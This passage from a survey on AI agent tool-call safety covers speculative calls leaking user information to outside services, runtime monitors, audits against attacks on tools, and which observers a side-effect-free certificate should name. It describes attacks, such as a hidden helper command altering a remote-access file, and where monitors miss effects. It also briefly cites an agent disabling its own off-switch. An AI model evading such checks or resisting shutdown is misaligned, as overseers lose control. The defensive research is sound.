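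Both follow almost directly from the definitions. They matter because many runtimes rely on undoing abandoned work or on a read-only rule, and neither method was designed to limit what observers learn.

The proposed alternative is a monitor that checks each call before it leaves the runtime. The monitor can send the call unchanged, replace sensitive arguments with more general ones, use a trusted local substitute for the outside service, hold the call until the agent needs it, or block it. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that such a monitor keeps forbidden information out of Δᵢ if every call and log entry passes through it first, the labels for sensitive data are correct, and the rewritten calls and substitutes remove what they are supposed to remove.

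### What the extra calls revealed

In each test, the attacker was a language model that tried to pick the user's sensitive topic from a list. The fixed-plan test specified in advance which calls each task needed, so that only the speculative calls could make a difference. In the other tests, a live model planned the calls. The table shows how often the attacker was right:

| Test | No speculation | All guesses sent | Read-only guesses sent | Arguments rewritten | Local substitutes |
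|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, 30 tasks | 44% | 97% | 97% | 53% | 42% |
| Live planner, 30 tasks | 34% | 49% | 49% | 4% | 0% |
| Live planner, 30 tasks on health, work and finance | 7% | 26% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Live planner, 150 tasks with the same guesses replayed | 8% | 10% | 12% | 3% | 0% |

The read-only rule had little chance to help because all five tools in the prototype search for or look up information. In the fixed-plan test, the services received about four calls per task with or without the rule. The result confirms that reads can leak information, but it doesn't show how much the rule would help an agent that might also send messages speculatively.

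Rewriting and local substitution sometimes gave the attacker less information than it had without speculation, because they can also hide calls that the agent turns out to need. In a variant of the 150-task test that ran the planner separately for each policy, local substitution sent no calls to outside services, so the attacker had nothing to read.

The replay in the last row compared the policies most carefully. A live planner might make different guesses each time, so Mohammadi and colleagues recorded its guesses three times for each of the 150 tasks and put the same guesses through all twelve policies. Sending every guess raised the attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 10.4%. The evidence for this increase is borderline (p = 0.052), since a difference at least this large would occur about one time in twenty if speculation had no effect. Rewriting lowered the rate to 2.9%, a change that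 chance is very unlikely to explain (p < 0.0001). The slightly higher rate under the read-only rule is probably noise, because a rule that can only remove calls gives the attacker nothing new to read.

Mohammadi and colleagues say the gap in the replay was small because the replay, unlike the fixed-plan test, didn't hold the needed calls constant. The fixed-plan test is better for showing that ghost calls can cause a leak. The live tests, in which speculation added 2 to 19 percentage points, are a better guide to how much it adds in ordinary use.

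The success rates also depend on the attacker's list. Picking at random from 150 topics would succeed less than 1% of the time. When the list contained only the right topic and ten unrelated ones, the attacker succeeded at least 90% of the time if every guess went out. Without a list, the strongest attacker named a topic close to the right one in about 13% of cases across all policies, compared with 33% when it could choose from a list of 30. A provider that already suspects something about a user can therefore learn more from the same calls. The ranking of the main policies was the same with three attacker models.

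Most of the information was in the arguments. Hiding the tools' names or replacing the services' addresses with neutral ones made no difference. A filter that removed recognisable personal details, such as names, left the replay result at 12%, because a search for apartments can reveal a user's plans without containing such details.

Mohammadi and colleagues also built a policy modelled on FIDES. The attacker succeeded 13% of the time against it, about as often as with no policy, because the policy let agents send sensitive topics to services approved for those topics. FIDES itself aims to control where labelled data can go, so the result doesn't mean it fails at that task.

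In a test with DuckDuckGo's real search service, rewriting the arguments reduced the attacker's success from 49% to 4% on 30 tasks, each run three times. With Brave Search, it fell from 67% to 44%, but on only nine tasks, each run once. In a separate DuckDuckGo test, designed to measure speed, the attacker succeeded 30% of the time without speculation and 39% with it. The attacker in all these tests was still a language model reading the queries, so the results show what a search company could infer, not what it does with its records.

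An attacking co-tenant that knew the possible topics identified the right one in all nine tasks by checking what was in a shared cache, but one that had to learn from other tasks which entries to check did not identify the topic in any of them.

### What speculation costs and what remains unprotected

Speculation saved little time in these experiments. With DuckDuckGo, the median task took 7.9 seconds instead of 8.4. When each task involved at least three parallel calls, the median fell from 5.0 seconds to 4.4, a saving of 12.3%. The saving was 11.3% with rewritten arguments and 9.6% with local substitutes. A language model judged 77% to 83% of tasks successful under every policy, with no clear difference between policies.

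On these figures, a company could turn speculation off for sensitive tasks, and each would take about half a second longer. Speculation could save more time with slower tools. Mohammadi and colleagues caution that their timings rank the policies but do not predict the speed of a commercial system.

The monitor's guarantee is also further from practical use than one might conclude from the attack results, because it requires correct labels. The prototype gave every argument the same label without reading it, so its argument labels matched the language model's only 31% of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about labels does not hold. Labelling errors affect the comparison between policies less, since all the policies used the same labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled about 20% of sensitive items as public, the attacker's success rate rose to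 6% with rewriting and 8% with local substitutes, still below the 12% with no policy.

Some observers remain outside the monitor's control. If the agent's model runs on another company's computers, that company sees the user's request and all the possible next steps before the monitor acts. The experiments treat this company as trusted.

They also don't measure how speculation affects other users through delays or shared request limits. In the 150-task replay, the planner made about eight guesses per task. If each guess were a call to get_customer, the agent would use up the shared allowance of 100 requests during its thirteenth task of the hour. Colleagues' lookups would then be refused, even though the agent didn't need most of the calls it had made.

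## Which observer should a safety certificate for a tool call name?

A certificate for a tool call states that the call has some property, such as being side-effect-free, and gives evidence for it. A runtime that accepts the certificate can allow the call without a further check. Agents' runtimes already use MCP's hints this way, but the hints come without evidence and don't specify an observer. Anyone who wants to issue a certificate that improves on these hints has to decide whose view it covers. Researchers who design benchmarks, insurance contracts and security systems have chosen different observers, and there is a good case for each.

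### The agent's view and the final state

The agent's own view is the easiest to certify, because everything the agent sees passes through the runtime. That view also determines what the agent does next. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, considers a payment that goes through but whose reply is lost. The agent sees the same timeout it might see if the payment had failed, so even a very capable model can't be sure whether to retry. A better interface could reveal what happened or make a retry safe either way. In Wang's tests with three families of language models, interfaces that handled effects explicitly lowered the rate of duplicates by 57 percentage points.

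The lost reply also shows why the agent can't be the only observer. If the agent can't query the account, the payment is side-effect-free for the agent, even though the money has gone.

Many benchmarks instead check the service's stored data after the agent finishes. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the tests in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, accept any route to the right result but detect unwanted changes along the way. Li and colleagues' Thinkingbox takes the same approach to 507 business tasks, such as refunding one item without altering anyone else's order. Many failed attempts made valid changes and ended without an error, so the tools' replies alone would not have revealed the failure. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a similar case in which every visible step seemed to succeed and the user received a clear report of success, but the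 database was wrong.

What the agent sees and what the database contains can vary independently. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tests this in AppWorld with 1,040 runs that start partway through a task. The agent has a receipt that marks a database change as successful or failed, and the change is either present or absent regardless of the receipt.

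*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses an especially strict final-state check. It compares the whole database before and after a task. The task passes only if every change is one that the task called for or affects only fields on a list of exceptions, such as the time of the last update. This check would catch the new last-viewed date in effect (b) of get_customer, unless that field were on the list.

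Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications, analytics and caching as irrelevant because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for scoring an agent, but a coworker who receives a notification might consider it relevant. Comparing two snapshots also misses any change that someone makes and then reverses between them. It misses effect (e) too, because sending an address to the mapping company doesn't change the customer database.

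Even checking can have side effects. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) found a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database to replay the correct solution and never restores the database afterwards. The score is right, but a separate program that later inspects the database finds the state left by the correct solution and may wrongly pass an agent that failed.

### Contracts, recipients and attackers

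Chen in effect leaves the choice of observer to an insurance contract. The contract names the components that count and sets how quickly and cheaply the agent must be able to undo a change for it to be ignored. Both sides know in advance what the policy covers, and neither can redefine it after a loss. But people affected by the agent's actions may not be parties to the contract. If the insurer and the company leave out the shared request quota, the contract doesn't protect a colleague whose lookup fails because the agent used up the quota.

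The certificate could instead name everyone who receives data. Restoring a database from a backup doesn't undo a disclosure. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, even an empty query can reveal something about the user if it goes to a hospital's cancer records, for example. The list of recipients therefore has to include whoever runs the logs, caches and monitoring systems that the call passes through. It would still leave out people who lose something without receiving data, such as a customer whose order the agent deletes.

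A certificate could also cover a worst-case attacker, who sees everything that any party can see and chooses the later calls. Naming this one observer can replace a long list, because the guarantee extends to every weaker observer. But the certificate must still specify what the attacker cannot do, because no call would qualify if the attacker had no limits. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, for example, assumes that an attacker controls what the tools return, but not the user's request or the list of tools.

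### Weighting changes by what they make possible

The tests for all the observers so far check only whether a view differs, so a new timestamp can count as much as a deleted database. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have developed penalties that depend on how much a change matters.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many options an action closes off. Let s be the state after the action and s′ the state if the agent had done nothing instead. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to another state x, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty is

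d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Suppose the state consists only of the request counter, which ranges from 0 to 100 and never resets. With 60 requests left, the agent can reach 61 of the 101 states. After one lookup, it can reach 60. If R does not depend on how long the agent takes, the penalty for the lookup is 1/101. The penalty for an action that used up all 60 remaining requests would be 60/101.

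Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could still expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, the penalty is

the sum, over all goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

This method, attainable utility preservation, penalises increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty for decreases alone would not discourage this. The designer does not have to know which goals matter. In simple simulated grids, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals could be enough.

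We can treat either measure as an observer whose view is a list of numbers, one for each goal or state. In Turner and colleagues' version, a penalty of zero means that the list is the same whether or not the agent acts. In relative reachability, the list can differ even when the penalty is zero, because the penalty does not count improvements.

The comparison also needs a time horizon. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later but breaks when it falls off the end. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what happens over the following steps if the agent does nothing more. A side-effect-free call has to pass a stricter test, in which anyone may make any later calls.

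Both penalties measure what the agent can still do, which limits their use in a certificate. If the request counter resets every hour, the agent can eventually get back to any number of requests. The penalty for a lookup then falls to zero if R ignores time, even though a colleague's request may fail before the reset. Sending an address to the mapping company also incurs no penalty unless the model of the world includes who knows the address. A company that weights changes by how much they matter still has to decide whom they matter to.

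*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents in a way that could include other people's interests. It replaces the goals with any set of scorers, such as smaller models that assess safety. Each scorer rates the proposed action and a cautious default, and the differences add up to a penalty. The system increases the penalty's weight after a bad outcome and reduces it after a good one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. This guarantee covers only the average over many actions, so it doesn't show that a particular call is safe for a runtime to leave unchecked.

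### The argument from the skipped check

One way to choose between these observers is to ask what the certificate is for:

1. A certificate lets a runtime skip a check.
2. The check protected certain parties.
3. Therefore, the certificate must cover what those parties can see.

The first premise describes most practical uses. *Least-Privilege Auditing*, for example, has a language model write a plan from the user's request and then checks each call against the plan. When replayed on an older agent's logs, the full audit cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged at least one call in 40% of legitimate tasks. Letting the agent read the user's own data without an audit removed many of these false alarms, and no additional attacks got through at the harmful step. Security got worse when the web-page fetcher also skipped the audit. The paper's "local read" category thus works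 as a certificate, and wrongly including a tool in it can weaken security. How much this matters for current agents is uncertain, because in a small live test with a newer agent no attack succeeded even without the audit.

If a company uses a certificate only to inform its auditors, nobody loses any protection and the argument doesn't apply.

The second premise depends on what the check could have caught. Suppose the user normally approves each lookup through a prompt that reads "Look up customer 7?" The prompt doesn't mention the mapping company, so a user who doesn't know about the transfer can't object to it. Skipping the prompt leaves the customer no worse off in this respect. The argument therefore sets a minimum for which observers the certificate should cover. A company may have good reasons, unrelated to the prompt, to cover the mapping company anyway.

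A certificate may have to cover the view of someone other than the person the check protects. Suppose the prompt mentions that a customer's address will go to a mapping company, and so protects the customer's privacy. The customer sees nothing when the company receives the address, so a certificate that covered only the customer's view would pass, and the customer would lose the protection. The certificate has to cover the mapping company's view, even though the check was never meant to protect that company.

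The certificate should cover every view through which the call could harm a protected party, whether the view belongs to that party or to someone else. Some harms involve no view, such as damage to a machine whose sensors still read normal, and then the certificate should cover the state of the machine itself. On this account, no single observer is right for every certificate, because different checks protect different people.

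### Four checks that a certificate might replace

| What the runtime wants to do | Property it needs | Observers to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the user's approval | The call is side-effect-free | The user, others who share the service, and anyone who receives data about the people the approval protects |
| Retry after a timeout | A repeat makes no difference, even if others act in between | Whoever would suffer from a duplicate, and the agent, which has to understand the second reply |
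| Swap two calls | They commute, including their results | The agent, others who use the same resources, and anyone for whom the order matters |
| Run a preview | The preview is side-effect-free and predicts the real call | Everyone outside the test copy, and the person who decides on the basis of the preview |

When a certificate is used for approval, it has to compare making the call with not making it, because the user could have refused. Showing that an observer can't tell which customer the agent looked up isn't enough. get_customer currently fails this test for the mapping company and for colleagues who see the last-viewed date.

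**Retries.** A retry compares two calls with one, and the user may already have accepted the effects of one. A second call to get_customer uses another request and sends the address again. Mansoor and colleagues have the agent check an action's outcome before retrying it, and assume that these checks are safe to repeat because they are read-only. If the agent checked by calling get_customer once a minute, it would use 60 of the 100 shared requests in an hour and send the mapping company 60 messages.

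Reordering two lookups of different customers doesn't change the records they return, as long as at least two requests remain. With one request left, only the first lookup succeeds. Reordering also changes the order of the log lines, which may matter to an auditor investigating who learned what and when.

A preview that contacts the real mapping service discloses the address before the user decides whether to approve the call. The runtime could replace the service with a local stand-in, but the preview must still show that the real call would send the address, so that the user knows what they are approving.

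### Outsiders and strict tests

A critic might object that nobody can list every outsider who might notice a call. Trofimov and Novikov accept that their own catalogue of failures can't be complete, because outside parties may react in unlimited ways.

A company can list channels instead of people. Data leaves a system only through its outputs, such as network connections, shared storage and response times, and the company can block any connection that isn't on the list. Mohammadi and colleagues' monitor similarly holds or blocks a call if any of the call's labels is missing. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), which concerns tools that change after an agent has planned a call, likewise stops automatic reuse of an approval if an effect is unknown.

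The company also doesn't have to trace data past the first recipient. If a call doesn't affect what the mapping company sees, it doesn't affect what is seen by anyone who learns about the call only from the mapping company. This reply works best for tools the company runs itself. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the company can't block that server's connections and has to assume the operator may pass on anything it receives.

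A certificate can also be too strict. Almost every remote call adds to a log, uses some capacity or delays another request, so hardly any call will qualify if the certificate has to cover every such difference.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) describes a similar choice for agents acting on information that may be out of date. In its example, an agent has read that a data snapshot is ready for release. Before the agent releases it, an audit may update the snapshot's record without affecting whether it is ready, or the snapshot may fail a test. A check on the record's version number stops the release in both cases, while a check on whether the snapshot is still ready stops it only if the test failed.

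A certificate can likewise cover whether a colleague's next lookup succeeds, rather than the exact number of requests left, and set a limit on the number of further requests. It should also list the details it ignores, as Agent-Diff does with its exceptions, so that anyone who cares about one of them can object.

### When observers react

If an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has bought materials to fulfil it, the withdrawal doesn't reverse the purchase. Trofimov and Novikov call this *phantom compensation*. The runtime didn't make the purchase and may have no record of it, so it has nothing to undo.

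A final-state check could miss this, because the company's database may look as if nothing had happened once the agent has withdrawn the offer. A certificate based on the supplier's view would account for it, because the supplier received an offer in only one of the two runs.

This suggests a general reply to the objection that certificates ignore reactions. In a deterministic system where each party decides what to do from what it has seen, and with the agent's own later calls held fixed, a call that changes no other party's view gives nobody a reason to act differently. If a certificate covers only some of the parties, the others may still react to the call in ways that the covered parties see. For example, the mapping company might use the address to send the customer an advertisement. A certificate that covers the customer but not the mapping company therefore has to state the assumption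 that the mapping company will act the same with or without the call.

If the call has a visible effect, Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only remedy is to prevent it. A runtime could hold the offer back until the company is sure it wants to proceed. This is difficult in a negotiation, because an agent has to send an offer to learn how the supplier will respond. A certificate that the offer can be withdrawn would not justify sending it without approval.

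### Calls that do harm together

Cordon's main example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to the team's Slack channel. Each step is routine, but the summary may expose the key to people who should not have it.

Cordon's designers argue that a mechanism which checks one call at a time can't reliably prevent this. Let H be the full history of a run and π(H) the part that the mechanism sees. Suppose H is forbidden, another history H′ is allowed, and

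π(H) = π(H′).

A mechanism that checks only a message's text has to treat a leak and a harmless message the same way if their text is identical, so it is wrong about one of them. For instance, a Slack filter that checks the text "restart with code 4417" can't determine whether the code came from a secret log or a public manual.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't follow that certificates for single calls are useless. If each call in a sequence is side-effect-free for an observer, in every state and whatever calls come later, then so is the whole sequence. Reading the log may well be side-effect-free for everyone in the Slack channel. The harm comes from the message, which is a separate call with an obvious effect. The certificate for the first call is therefore correct, but the runtime still has to check the second, and checking it properly requires a record of where the text came from.

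Cordon keeps that information by treating a whole task as one transaction. It records which results the agent used to produce later ones, makes file changes in a temporary copy, and holds outgoing messages in a queue. At the end it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both.

The designers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command secretly changed a file that controls remote access. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden effect in all 45 workflows. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 in time.

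The result is less impressive than it looks because the designers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon is meant to catch and compared it with stand-ins instead of actual products. Every workflow contained a forbidden effect, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45. Cordon probably did not do this, since in separate tests on harmless tasks it completed 90% of customer-service tasks, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected agent, and both completed every command-line task. Cordon also covers only effects that it can observe. It could hold back an agent's call to get_customer, but once it released the call, it would not see the service's message to the mapping company.

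Calls can also do harm cumulatively, so a certificate with a limit must account for their combined effect. Chen's insurance scheme charges each action according to the total exposure so far. Suppose the total charge for exposing n customer records is n². An agent that looks up ten customers one at a time pays 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 19 = 100, the same as for exporting all ten at once. But if the count restarts with every session, ten sessions with one lookup each cost only 10. Chen therefore says that the contract must link sessions, related companies and agents that act for one another. Similarly, if several agents rely on certificates that allow a limited number of further requests, their runtimes need a shared count.

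### A certificate for get_customer

The table shows which observers can detect each effect of get_customer by comparing what they see with and without the call. Its entries hold if nobody can time the replies and a refused lookup has no other effects. The other user sees only the replies to their own lookups, and the state check covers everything the service stores. "Later" means the observer may notice once the quota runs out.

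| Effect | Agent | Colleague viewing the page | Other user of the quota | Auditor reading the log | Mapping company | State check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stores the record in a cache | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| (b) Updates the last-viewed date | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| (c) Adds a line to the log | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| (d) Uses a shared request | later | later | later | later | later | yes |
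| (e) Sends the address | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

The state check detects every effect except the disclosure. Effect (d) can eventually become visible to every observer, because when a lookup is refused, no date appears on the page, no line is added to the log and no message goes to the mapping company.

Recent certificate designs concentrate on making the evidence easy to check. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) attaches records of how the action ran and who approved it. *PACE* (2026) includes the inputs to each decision, so that a program can repeat the checks instead of relying on the verdict. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* ties each certificate to a particular tool version, account, destination and set of arguments. A program then checks that the tool's listed effects are within what the company has approved, but the design relies on human reviewers to make sure the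 list is complete. If the reviewers overlooked the message to the mapping company, the program's check could still pass.

A certificate for get_customer also needs to state its observers, channels and time horizon. For the tool as it stands, it might read:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Call | get_customer(7), made once by the support agent, using the current version of the tool |
| Starting conditions | At least 60 requests remain this hour, and every cached record matches the database |
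| Observers | Other users of the lookup tool |
| Channels | The records and refusals they receive, but not the time these take |
| Time horizon | Until the hourly reset, with at most 59 other requests after the counter is read |
| Property | Side-effect-free |
| Evidence | A proof that the tools keep the cache correct, and a reading of the request counter just before the call |
| Assumptions | No other program changes the database, and everyone else does the same things with or without the call |
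| Not covered | Colleagues who view the customer's page, auditors, the mapping company, and anyone who can time replies |

The limit is 59 because 60 requests are left at the start and the agent's lookup uses one. Any request beyond those 60 would fail. If the agent makes a second lookup under a similar certificate, that lookup counts as one of the 59.

A runtime could use this certificate to make a speculative lookup without causing other users' requests to fail, but not to skip an approval that protects customers' addresses. Before the runtime could skip that approval, the company would have to block the tool's connection to the mapping company. If the company also stopped the agent's lookups from updating the last-viewed date, the certificate could cover both the mapping company and colleagues who view the page, with the same limit on further requests. It would still list auditors as not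 covered, because the company wants them to see that the lookup took place.
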